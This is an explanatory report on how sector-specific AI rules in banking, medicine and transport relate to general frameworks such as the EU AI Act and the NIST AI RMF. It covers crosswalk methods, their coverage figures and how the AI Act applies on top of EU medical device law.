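# Sector-specific AI rules: inheriting from general frameworks or standing alone

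## What it means for a sector rule to inherit or stand alone

Sector-specific AI rules are the laws, regulations, guidelines and industry codes that govern AI in a single field, such as medicine, banking or aviation. General frameworks cover AI in every field. The two best known are the European Union's AI Act, a binding law of 2024, and the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Legal scholars call general frameworks "horizontal" and sector rules "vertical". A sector rule inherits if its writers adapt its AI requirements from a general framework, and stands alone if they base the requirements on the sector's own law and practice.

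A credit-scoring model uses a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate how likely they are to default. A bank in Madrid that builds one for its own customers will have to comply with the AI Act, which counts the credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. The bank is the model's provider because it developed the model, and its deployer because it uses it. EU banking law also applies to the model. For a bank in Ohio with an identical model, the main rules come from its supervisors' guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a quantitative model is wrong or misused. That guidance grew out of banking supervision and isn't based on an AI framework. The Ohio bank may also adopt a set of 230 control objectives that adapts NIST's framework to banking. Different groups wrote the AI Act, the supervisors' guidance and the control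 objectives, and only the control objectives are plainly optional.

### Four forms of inheritance, and the standalone code

In layered application, the general law and the sector law both apply directly to the same product or firm. The Madrid bank is in this position, as is the maker of an AI diagnostic tool that must satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's Medical Device Regulation. With written-in requirements, lawmakers instead copy or adapt the general law's requirements into the sector law, so that only the sector law applies for most purposes. The EU chose this approach for machinery in 2026. A profile is a sector version of a voluntary framework that keeps the framework's structure and adds detailed controls, such as the 230 objectives for American banks.

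Deference runs the other way, with the general law treating a firm that complies with a sector rule as complying with the general law too. The general AI laws of Colorado and South Korea both defer to sector rules. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, added a similar clause to the Act. A high-risk AI system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act now automatically satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act is itself a general law, covering all products with digital elements, so this is deference between two general laws.

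A standalone code has none of these links. The American model-risk guidance is one example.

In practice, the arrangements differ when the general framework is amended. Under layered application, the amendment applies directly to the Madrid bank. Where lawmakers have written the requirements into sector law, the bank or manufacturer is unaffected until they amend that law too. A profile stays the same until a new version is issued. A standalone code does not change, which reassures firms if the general framework is unstable but is a problem if the framework has just been updated to cover a new kind of risk.

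Three questions are useful for comparing arrangements: who must comply or chooses to, which uses of AI neither the general framework nor the sector rule covers, and how the arrangement handles risks that exist only in that sector, such as a surgical robot failing mid-operation.

### General or sectoral, binding or voluntary

Whether a rule is general or sectoral is a separate choice from whether it is binding. People confuse the two because they coincide in the best-known cases. The EU has a binding general law, while Washington has mostly produced non-binding sector guidance, so it is easy to attribute the effects of legal force to generality. *A question of style?* (Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein, 2026) describes the American federal approach as piecemeal and voluntary, relying heavily on self-regulation and sector-specific guidelines. It also finds intense binding activity in the individual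 states, so the contrast with the EU is weaker once state rules are counted.

Rules can be general or sectoral, and binding or voluntary, and all four combinations exist. The AI Act is general and binding, the AI RMF is general and voluntary, the EU's Medical Device Regulation is sectoral and binding, and a bank profile of the AI RMF is sectoral and voluntary. A sector rule can also differ in legal force from the framework it draws on. A regulator could copy a voluntary framework such as the AI RMF into a binding sector regulation, and its provisions would become law for that sector without NIST having any say.

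### The structure and dates of the EU AI Act

The AI Act bans some AI practices outright, places strict requirements on high-risk systems, requires disclosure from certain others, such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. In Europe, sector rules that inherit from the Act mainly take on its high-risk requirements, in Articles 8 to 15. Article 8 sets the general duty to comply, taking into account the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life, including tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider sets in advance. Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Articles 11 to 13 cover technical documentation, automatic logs and the information given to deployers, Article 14 covers human oversight, and Article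 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

These articles contain no rules specific to loans, tumours or aircraft. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. European standards bodies are responsible for turning such phrases into requirements that engineers can test.

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the two current routes by which a system becomes high-risk. One is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including credit scoring), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A provider can avoid the classification by documenting that its system does not pose a significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to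 systems that profile individuals, and credit scoring is profiling more or less by definition.

The other route is Annex I, a list of EU product laws. An AI system qualifies if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body before sale. Under the 2026 amendments, software that serves only convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

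Annex I has two sections, and the difference between them is the difference between two forms of inheritance.

| Route into the high-risk class | Examples | Where the AI requirements come from | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III | Credit scoring, hiring, exam marking | The AI Act, beside any sector law | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, Section A (11 product laws) | Medical devices, lifts, toys | The AI Act and the product law together | 2 August 2028 |
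| Annex I, Section B (9 laws) | Cars, trains, drones, machinery | The sector law, once it contains matching requirements | Machinery by 2 August 2028; the others when their own rules change |

For Section A products, providers may fold the Act's testing and paperwork into the procedures that product law already requires, and the European Commission has until August 2027 to specify where equivalent product rules can limit the Act's requirements. The European Union defends applying both sets of rules on the ground that the Act complements product law without duplicating it, because it covers risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable model behaviour and lack of transparency. Whether this holds in practice depends on how much the Act overlaps with the product law, which varies considerably from one product law to another.

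Almost none of the Act applies directly to Section B products. The exceptions are the classification rule, a provision on testing in real-world conditions, the articles that amend the sector laws, and some closing provisions. Requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 are to be introduced "in due course" through the sector laws. Until then, an AI system that steers a car can be classified as high-risk while none of the Act's high-risk requirements binds its maker.

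The dates in the table replace the original deadlines of 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation, 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, a few days before the first of the original deadlines. The European Union said it delayed them because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise compliance were late.

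The transition is also generous. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, and providers may keep selling units of the same type and model. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that puts its credit model into service in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design could therefore run it for years without meeting Articles 8 to 15. As of December 2026, no one has yet had to comply with the high-risk requirements, so claims from either side about how much they burden particular sectors are still forecasts.

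### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

A 2020 act of Congress directed NIST to develop what became the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). NIST wrote it with companies, researchers and public bodies over three workshops and two public drafts. The framework is voluntary, not specific to any sector and, in NIST's phrase, "use-case agnostic". One part describes a trustworthy AI system as one that works reliably and safely, withstands attacks, protects privacy, keeps harmful bias under control, and lets people understand its outputs and know who answers for them. The other part, the Core, divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage.

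The credit model illustrates the four functions. To govern, the bank decides who is responsible for its models, what risks it will accept and who can stop a project. To map, it writes down what the model is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. To measure, it checks the model's error rates, differences between groups of applicants, and performance as the economy shifts. To manage, it ranks the problems it has found, then fixes, restricts or withdraws the model. Governing is continuous and covers the whole organisation, while the other three functions apply to particular systems at particular stages.

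Each function divides into categories and subcategories, which makes the framework easy to inherit from because a profile writer can attach a concrete control to each entry. The framework has no pass mark, though, so two banks could both follow it conscientiously and end up with very different tolerances for error.

NIST has written one profile of its own, the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, which identifies risks specific to generative AI and proposes actions to address them. Because it covers a technology wherever people use it, it belongs with the main framework more than with the sector versions. The overview page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* also mentions a concept note of 7 April 2026 for operators of critical infrastructure, which is closer to a sector profile.

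The framework is under revision. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion. This is a real drawback of inheritance for a sector body that has built a profile on version 1.0, since a change of administration can alter the text its controls refer to. Fair-lending statutes bind American banks whatever NIST removes, so the changes would mostly affect their cross-references, but they could do more harm in a sector without such statutes.

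### The case for each approach

In 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, compared it with China's approach. China had written separate binding rules for recommendation algorithms and for "deep synthesis", the generation of synthetic images, voices and other content. The recommendation rule required companies to avoid price discrimination and punishing workloads for delivery drivers, while the deep-synthesis rule required them to get consent from people whose face or voice the software altered. Neither requirement would make sense in the other rule. But both rules used the same registry, where developers file information about their algorithms, and the EU left exact thresholds to more specialised bodies. Carnegie concluded that "neither approach can stand fully on its own".

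The comparison has held up fairly well, with two qualifications. First, China's rules target types of algorithm that are used in many industries, whereas a banking supervisor oversees one industry and already has decades of law covering it. Carnegie's warning that vertical rules pile up into an expensive patchwork therefore applies less to an old sector code than to a series of new freestanding ones. Second, Carnegie worried that industry would dominate the European standards bodies and weaken the requirements, but a simpler problem arose earlier. The standards were not ready, so lawmakers postponed the requirements.

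Inheriting from a general framework avoids repeated work. Carnegie observed that AI systems in very different fields raise the same themes of transparency, robustness and accountability, and a government with few experts does better to deal with them once. A company that sells a scoring model to banks and a triage tool to hospitals can document both in the same terms, and an auditor can move between them. A general framework also covers uses that no sector regulator oversees, such as software that filters job applications, watches students during exams or ranks warehouse workers. In the EU, all of these fall under Annex III of the AI Act. Finally, a small or overstretched regulator can adapt an existing text far sooner than it can write one.

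However, that cover depends on how well the Act's list is drawn. The Act fixes its risk categories in advance instead of assessing systems case by case. A health app that falls outside both the legal definition of a medical device and Annex III therefore carries none of the high-risk duties, even if patients rely on it. A tool that only finds duplicate job applications, by contrast, can fall within a listed area, and its provider then has to document why it should not count as high-risk. The Act's definition of AI covers predictable rule-based software as well as machine learning, although lawmakers were mostly worried about unpredictable systems. These results fit poorly with the Act's stated principle that duties should rise with risk.

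The AI Act is also unclear about how to weigh a system's benefits. The Commission considers benefit as one of eleven criteria when deciding whether to add a use to Annex III. Once a system is on the list, Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but has no explicit step for weighing that risk against the system's benefits. The Medical Device Regulation has such a step, which lets a manufacturer keep a risk that the clinical benefit outweighs. "Acceptable" could be read to include benefits, but the text leaves this open, and a sector that adopts the Act's requirements inherits the uncertainty.

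Standalone codes look best at this level of detail. How accurate a cancer screening tool must be depends on how much harm a missed tumour does compared with a needless biopsy, and a regulator who has spent years on such trade-offs can set a number. An explanation of the model's output may help a doctor who has ten minutes to consider it, but not a car that has to brake within half a second. A sector code can require explanations in the first case and omit them in the second, while a general law needs wording loose enough for both. A sector code also spares firms from having to follow two laws that may use different definitions for the same company and require two versions of the same record.

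But Carnegie pointed out that agencies that don't coordinate keep reinventing the same tools, and that a sector regulator without money or technical staff will be unable to oversee companies effectively. It also noted how easily American agencies' interpretations of the law can reverse when the presidency changes hands. Their interpretation of explanation requirements for algorithms used in credit decisions reversed between the Trump and Biden administrations.

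The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, also warns, based on experience in other areas of regulation, that sector regulators do worse when their other objectives conflict with keeping products safe and trustworthy. A supervisor whose main job is to keep banks solvent will check carefully that a credit model predicts default, but has less reason to check whether it is fair to rejected applicants.

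Most of the disagreement is probably about the regulator. If it already has legal authority over the harm, staff who understand the technology, and a mandate that does not conflict with preventing the harm, a second set of requirements from a general law adds mainly paperwork. If it lacks any one of these, the standalone code leaves a gap that a general framework could fill. How many sectors have a regulator that meets all three conditions is an empirical question.

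### What generalists and specialists prefer

People's views on this question seem to depend partly on their jobs. *Generalist and specialist roles of policy actors* (Trein, Lemke and Varone, 2026) reports a survey of more than 190 organisations and individuals engaged in AI governance in France, Germany and Switzerland. The respondents came from banking, health, social welfare and the new field of AI policy. The paper uses Bayesian regression to test whether generalists, who are active across several policy sectors, want different things from specialists, who work mostly in one.

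Generalists, such as trade unions and public interest groups, were more likely to support broad AI regulation, while specialists, such as occupational associations and public administrations, leaned towards sector rules. The gap widened when respondents were asked about their own field. Support for joining a broader AI framework was markedly lower in fields with many specialists, especially health.

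The paper calls this "indicative evidence", which is about right. If the respondents divided evenly among three countries and four fields, there would be about sixteen in each combination, too few to say much about, for example, German health officials. The survey also measured what people want. A hospital association may resist a general AI law because it knows the law would fit badly, or because it wants to keep its good relations with its present regulator, and it could give the same answer in either case.

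*Policy Integration for Realists*, a companion paper that Trein and Varone (2026) presented in September, describes its survey in the same terms and also covers feasibility. Many respondents thought an integrated approach to AI regulation was important, but most did not believe that governments could put a fully integrated framework into practice and considered sector policies more realistic. Trein and Varone conclude that governments should prefer modest, targeted rules. This goes somewhat further than the data support, since the respondents include many of the specialists who would have to carry out an integrated framework and who, judging by the first paper, would rather not have one.

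## How crosswalks between frameworks are made and what they can show

The usual way to find out how far two sets of rules overlap is to make a crosswalk, a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another. Companies make crosswalks so that the same paperwork can serve two frameworks, and regulators make them to look for gaps and duplication. The European Banking Authority has compared the AI Act with EU banking law in this way.

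Anyone making a crosswalk has to settle several questions before matching provisions, and the answers can change the result a good deal.

### Building a crosswalk step by step

The clearest published method for making crosswalks comes from cybersecurity and privacy, where overlapping frameworks have been a problem for much longer than in AI. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set it out for NIST in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, and they expect it to work for other kinds of text too.

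The maker of a crosswalk first chooses the two texts and writes down who will use the crosswalk and why, which kinds of provision it compares, in which direction, and how exhaustively. Without this record, users have to guess what a match means.

The next step is to split each text into provisions small enough to compare. Article 10 of the AI Act, on data, can count as one provision or as a dozen. Large pieces almost always match something in the other text, but very small ones may take too long to compare.

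Then the maker searches the other text for a counterpart to each provision. Scarfone and colleagues advise recording only the strongest direct relationships, because a table full of weak ones is of little use. This is sensible, but the cut-off is a matter of judgement, and two competent people may set it differently.

The last step is to label each match. NIST's method uses five labels from set theory and treats each provision as the set of things it calls for. The examples in the table are invented.

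| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Provision A | Provision B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both ask for the same thing | Test the model before use | Do not use an untested model |
| Subset | B asks for everything in A, and more | Test the model before use | Test the model before use and every year |
| Superset | A asks for everything in B, and more | Keep logs and review them monthly | Keep logs |
| Intersects | They overlap, and each has something the other lacks | Test for accuracy and bias | Test for accuracy and security |
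| No relation | They have nothing in common | Test the model before use | Tell rejected applicants why |

A label also needs a rationale, which can be syntactic (comparing the wording), semantic (comparing the meaning) or functional (comparing the results of carrying out the provisions). For example, NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks contain almost the same sentence about managing identities and credentials, but the first refers to "users" and the second to "individuals". The sentences only intersect syntactically, but they are equal semantically if the two words mean the same thing in their own documents.

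Many mappings record that two provisions are related but don't label how. NIST calls this kind of mapping a "concept crosswalk", and it takes the least work to make. Anyone can make one from a labelled mapping by deleting the labels, but adding labels to a concept crosswalk means reading both texts again.

Labels also determine whether two crosswalks can be joined. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C, but the same inference doesn't hold for intersections. For example, a rule on data and logging overlaps with a rule on logging and incidents, which overlaps with a rule on incidents and staffing, yet the first and third rules have nothing in common.

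Because so much depends on judgement, Scarfone and colleagues recommend that other experts review a sample early on. A stricter check is to have a second coder match the same provisions independently. Researchers often measure the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

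If two coders agree on 80 per cent of the provisions and chance alone would give 50 per cent, kappa is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6.

### Coverage in two directions

Coverage is the share of one text's provisions that have a match in the other, so it depends on which text's provisions are counted. A bank that tests its model before use and every year also meets a rule that requires only a test before use, but a bank that tests only before use does not meet a rule that also requires yearly tests.

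In a hypothetical example, a general framework has 50 requirements and a sector code has 40. A coder finds 30 one-to-one matches and labels them from the framework's side.

| Framework requirement compared with its match in the sector code | Pairs | Does the code fully cover the framework requirement? | Does the framework fully cover the code requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | Yes | Yes |
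| Subset | 4 | Yes | No |
| Superset | 8 | No | Yes |
| Intersects | 8 | No | No |
| All matches | 30 | 14 | 18 |

If every match counts, the sector code covers 30 of the framework's 50 requirements (60 per cent). If only full matches count, it covers 14 (28 per cent). The framework covers 30 of the code's 40 requirements (75 per cent) if every match counts, and 18 (45 per cent) if only full matches count.

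One coder comparing two texts once has produced four coverage figures, ranging from 28 to 75 per cent. An industry group arguing that its code makes the framework unnecessary would naturally quote the 60 per cent figure. A firm that relied on it would still have some work to do on 36 of the framework's 50 requirements, because 20 have no match in the code and 16 have only a partial one.

In real texts, several provisions can together meet one requirement. If the framework asks for tests of accuracy and bias, and the code deals with accuracy in one clause and bias in another, each clause is only a partial match, but together they cover the requirement. A careful coder therefore combines the matches before judging whether coverage is full. Counting pair by pair, as in the example, can understate coverage.

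### Published crosswalks among general frameworks

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists about a dozen mappings between the AI RMF and other texts. The organizations that made them include Microsoft, an American standards committee, and public bodies in Singapore, Japan and South Korea. NIST staff check that a crosswalk reflects the AI RMF accurately, maps it to a resource freely available online, and doesn't advertise anything. NIST says that listing a crosswalk doesn't imply endorsement or mean that either text comprehensively covers the other.

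That warning applies to Microsoft's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, reviews and audits that an organisation uses to control its AI work. NIST hosts the table, which maps the AI RMF to the final draft of the standard. All 72 subcategories of the AI RMF have at least one match, and those matches include all 38 of the standard's controls. If any match counts as coverage, the two texts cover each other almost perfectly, which is hard to believe of a voluntary guide to risk and a standard against which auditors can certify organisations.

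This is probably because the bar for a match was low. None of the matches has a label, and some are weak. For example, the crosswalk matches the subcategory on the environmental impact of training AI models to the standard's entries on societal impacts and on computing resources. An organisation could list every server it owns and still not know how much electricity its training runs use. The crosswalk also contains errors, such as listing entry B.2.2 of the standard as "AI policy" in one row and as "Customers" in another.

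The table from NIST (2023) maps the AI RMF to AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework for AI systems. It matches all 19 of the AI RMF's categories, but very broadly. For example, the category on evaluating whether a system is trustworthy is matched to 11 of AI Verify's 12 headings. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the table as a guide to how adopting one framework can help meet the criteria of the other, but a firm still has to read both texts to learn which criteria it has met.

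A more detailed table listed by NIST (2025), supplied by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, starts from the 212 suggested actions in NIST's Generative AI Profile. Every action again has a match, but 19 of them match the same check, Accountability 9.10.1. Either that check is extremely broad or many of the matches are partial, and the table has no labels to show which. No second coder is reported for either AI Verify table or for Microsoft's.

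The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) covers the third pair of frameworks, matching ISO/IEC 42001 to AI Verify. It matches all five of the standard's controls on resources to a single AI Verify entry. The standard can't safely be used to link the other two frameworks, because unlabelled matches can't be chained safely.

Crosswalks also go out of date. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, which joined the list in August 2025, refers to a draft of that impact assessment standard, although the final version came out the same year.

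The most explicit method is in *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026), which combines 154 requirements into 12 controls for roads where cars, roadside equipment and cloud systems all use AI. The requirements come from ISO/IEC 42001 (55), the AI Act (37) and the AI RMF (62). For each pair of requirements, the team asked whether both call for the same action on the same object, whether one document would satisfy an assessor for both, and whether meeting one necessarily means meeting the other.

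Data quality is an example of how the tests apply. Twelve requirements concern datasets, but some are about the quality of the data and others about bias in what the model does with them, so they form two controls. Article 10 of the AI Act is more detailed than its counterparts, and an organisation that satisfies it also satisfies them, so it sets the standard for the data-quality control. One paragraph of Article 10, which permits developers to process sensitive personal data to detect bias, has no equivalent in ISO or NIST.

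The 12 controls cover 94.5 per cent of the ISO requirements, 91.9 per cent of those from the AI Act and 88.7 per cent of those from the AI RMF. The requirements they don't cover include internal audits and management reviews in the ISO standard, conformity assessment, registration and marking in the Act, and work with stakeholders in the AI RMF. These figures are high partly because the team first removed 8 of roughly 45 high-risk obligations in the Act, on the ground that they concern outside bodies and official procedures, and 10 of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories. If those are counted, the controls cover 34 of about 45 obligations and 55 of 72 subcategories, or roughly 76 per cent in both cases. The exclusions are defensible for engineers, but they would mislead a company that wants to know how much of the Act it has dealt with.

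The paper also reports perfect traceability, because its software found no broken links between requirements, controls and documents. However, the catalogue cites controls numbered A.12 to A.18, which do not exist in ISO/IEC 42001, where Annex A runs from A.2 to A.10. The software checks only that the catalogue's own entries connect. A second reader comparing the catalogue with the standard would probably have caught the error. Butt and colleagues acknowledge that a clean result does not show whether an expert would agree with the matches, and that no second coder has yet checked them. They plan to have two practitioners code a sample of 30 requirements, aiming for a kappa of at least 0.70.

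*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, August 2026) compares the same three frameworks with a looser method. Dhiman, the sole author, used document analysis to sort their contents into eight domains, such as data, human oversight and monitoring. He used no second coder and reports no count of matches or coverage figure. His account of what is hard to match is more useful. He explains that the AI Act governs particular systems and the parties responsible for them, the AI RMF governs the process of managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 governs the organisation.

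The Act and the AI RMF also assess risk differently. The Madrid bank's credit model is high-risk because credit scoring is on the Act's list, even if the bank finds little danger when it measures the model under the AI RMF. Dhiman argues for recording both results and never letting the favourable one replace the legal one, which seems right.

*SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026), published in July, adapts the AI RMF to Canada, where a federal AI bill died in January 2025 and organisations working nationally face five sets of federal and provincial rules. Etemad, the sole author, works for a Canadian firm called Scitus Solutions. His catalogue nearly doubled, from 31 controls in June 2025 to 57 in July 2026, as regulators issued their first findings on training data for generative AI and new threats emerged from AI agents and supply chains. This growth shows that the catalogue needs upkeep. The totals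 count controls, not matches between frameworks, so they don't give a coverage rate. Etemad demonstrates the catalogue with illustrative scenarios in visa processing, hospital radiology and hiring in Quebec.

### What a match leaves open

Even a labelled, double-checked crosswalk compares only the frameworks' texts. Two provisions can both require "appropriate" accuracy and be equal in every sense used in NIST's method, while one regulator accepts a model that is right 80 per cent of the time and another insists on 95. Such differences in strictness often lie in standards, guidance or inspectors' habits, which the coder didn't examine.

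Crosswalks also leave out legal force. In their coverage figures, Butt and colleagues give a binding obligation under the AI Act the same weight as a voluntary NIST subcategory, a problem they acknowledge. A firm that breaks the Act can be fined, whereas one that ignores the AI RMF risks at most the displeasure of customers or agencies that expect firms to follow it. Dhiman calls it a category error to treat a voluntary ISO certificate as evidence of compliance with the law. Under European law, a provider that follows an officially adopted harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the requirements the standard covers, but a crosswalk creates no such presumption.

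A crosswalk also doesn't show that an organisation complies. The Ohio bank could map all its controls to the AI RMF and never run the tests. Where several organisations share a system, it may be unclear who should run them. Butt and colleagues imagine a smart road junction that fails to detect a pedestrian. The carmaker blames the roadside data, the roadside supplier blames an update from the cloud, and the cloud operator blames the way the supplier configured the equipment. Each party can show that it complies with its own reading of one framework, but none holds the complete record.

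### Risks missing from both texts

Comparing two texts cannot reveal a risk that neither mentions. Finding such a risk requires checking the rules against an independent list of risks.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project that catalogues the dangers of AI, made a crosswalk between its classification of risks and AGORA, a database of AI laws, regulations and standards maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had it rate more than 950 documents. An April update, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), raised the number to over 1,000.

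| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation |
| Compromise of privacy | Centralisation of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

The "governance failure" entry should probably be struck out. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the language model does not apply this category well enough for the category's high ranking to count. The model also tends to find coverage wherever a document uses governance vocabulary. Six documents is a small base for choosing a model, and a systematic validation study is still under way, according to the initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*.

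The collection also consists mostly of US federal documents in English, and many are proposals. The ranking therefore reflects what US lawmakers have written about more than what is legally binding, and it is a poor guide to Europe or China.

The right-hand column is more reliable than the left. A model that marks risks as covered too readily will overstate coverage in the left-hand column, but it should seldom miss a law that directly addresses a risk. CSET's account of the earlier, smaller run also ranked AI welfare, multi-agent risks and economic and cultural devaluation as the least covered. For example, a sector regulator worried about trading agents from several banks reacting to one another would find little in these documents to adapt.

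The list of dangers used in a crosswalk limits what the crosswalk can show, because a danger that its compilers did not think of cannot appear as a gap. General lists are least likely to include dangers that only people in a field would recognise.

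## AI medical devices in the European Union: two laws at once

European law on medical devices was already long and strict before lawmakers passed the AI Act, so medicine is a hard test of applying one law on top of another. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), which took effect in May 2021, covers physical instruments and also software that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. A related law, the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR), covers tests on samples such as blood and interacts with the AI Act in much the same way.

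Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumours on chest scans, and a radiologist checks the marks before writing a report. The MDR calls the company the manufacturer. The AI Act calls it the provider, and calls the hospital that buys the software the deployer. From 2 August 2028 the company will have to satisfy both laws for the same product.

The fullest official account of how to do that is MDCG 2025-6 (MDCG, 2025), a set of questions and answers written jointly by the Medical Device Coordination Group and its counterpart for the AI Act, the Artificial Intelligence Board. National governments send representatives to both. The guidance isn't binding, and it predates the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, which changed some of the procedures it describes.

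### How the device class decides high-risk status

The MDR sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs a diagnosis is normally class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient or lead to needless surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The company would probably argue for IIb, though the risk of missed cancers could support a case for III.

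The tumour detector is high-risk under the AI Act in either class, because it is itself a medical device and the MDR requires an outside assessor to check it before sale. MDCG gives the following classifications for other products.

| Product | Outside assessor required? | High-risk by this route? |
|---|---|---|
| Most class I devices | No | No |
| Class I devices that are sterile, take measurements or are reusable surgical instruments | Yes | Yes |
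| Devices in classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| Non-sterile laboratory products in the IVDR's lowest class, A | No | No |
| Sterile class A products and all tests in classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| Devices that a hospital makes for its own use | No | No |

A device's class under medical device law determines its status under the AI Act, not the other way round. This gives the people who write device law considerable power over the AI Act. If they moved some diagnostic software down to class I, most of that software would no longer be high-risk, even though no one had voted to change the AI Act. The Act's bans and disclosure rules apply regardless of class.

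The last row of the table shows a gap. A hospital that writes its own tumour detector for its own patients must still meet the MDR's general safety requirements, but no outside assessor looks at the software and the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply through this route. A missed tumour harms the patient just as much as it would if the hospital had bought the software. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, is a partial backstop because it includes emergency triage. A triage tool in class I can therefore still be high-risk, although its provider checks its own compliance.

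The two laws also differ on patients who use a device themselves. The MDR can count them as "users", but the AI Act's definition of "deployer" excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that uses an AI device must assign competent people to oversee it. When a patient uses one alone at home, nobody has that duty, and safety depends almost entirely on what the manufacturer built in.

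### What the MDR demands and what the AI Act adds

MDCG starts from the premise that the MDR and IVDR cover the risks of medical software but do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. The two sets of requirements for the company compare as follows.

| Subject | Already in the MDR | Added by the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the product works | Clinical evidence of safety, performance and, where applicable, benefit to patients | Tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
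| Risk management | A continuous process over the device's whole life | Risks to fundamental rights, and risks from biased data |
| Data | Robust clinical data that represent the intended patients | Rules for the training, validation and testing data, with checks for bias |
| Records | Identifiers that trace each device through the supply chain | Automatic logs of what the system does |
| Human control | Design that reduces errors by users | Measures that let a person oversee the system and step in |

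The company can add the AI Act's elements to the quality management system the MDR already requires, and it can run one risk process for both laws. It must keep a single technical file for both. MDCG strongly encourages manufacturers to merge their paperwork, but a merged file must still satisfy each law in full.

Clinical evaluation under the MDR tests the finished product on patients like those it is meant for, while Article 10 of the AI Act covers the scans used to train the model, including where they came from and why they were collected. A company that bought its training scans years ago, with no record of their origin, could have excellent clinical results and still fail Article 10. A model trained on data that meets Article 10 could also fail its clinical evaluation, for example because it marks many harmless nodules and leads to needless biopsies.

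Logging is a clearer addition to the MDR's requirements. The MDR's identifiers let the manufacturer find out which hospitals have version 3.2 of the software, but an investigator looking into a missed tumour would need to know what the software did with that particular scan. The AI Act's logs provide that record.

The requirement on fundamental rights is vaguer. MDCG interprets the Act as requiring manufacturers to verify that a high-risk device does not infringe these rights, but it gives no method or threshold. For software that reads scans, the main concerns are privacy and whether the software works equally well for different groups of patients.

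Applying a general requirement such as human oversight can take medical knowledge. Oversight of the tumour detector is fairly simple, since the radiologist can ignore the marks. With a highly autonomous surgical robot, pressing a stop button halfway through a critical cut could leave the patient worse off. MDCG therefore advises that the software should not allow human intervention in such critical parts of an operation, and that the manufacturer should address the problem in its risk assessment. This advice is sensible but hard to derive from the text of Article 14, which sets the duty of oversight, and the general law works here because people who know surgery interpreted it.

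Device makers also cannot rely on compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices. They must show directly that they meet the security requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act.

### The outside assessor and monitoring after sale

The outside assessor is a "notified body", usually a testing company approved by a national authority. It audits the manufacturer's quality system, examines technical files and issues the certificate the software needs before it can go on sale. For AI devices, this assessment follows the MDR's procedure and also covers the AI Act's requirements, so the manufacturer doesn't need a second certificate from another assessor.

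However, following the MDR's procedure also means following its sampling rules. Before issuing a certificate, the assessor must examine the file of at least one representative device in each generic group for class IIb, and in each broader category for class IIa. MDCG confirms that the same rules apply to high-risk AI. If the company sells four similar detectors, the assessor might read the training-data records of one and certify all four. Sampling is reasonable for catheters that differ only in length, but less so for models trained on different scans, which can fail in unrelated ways.

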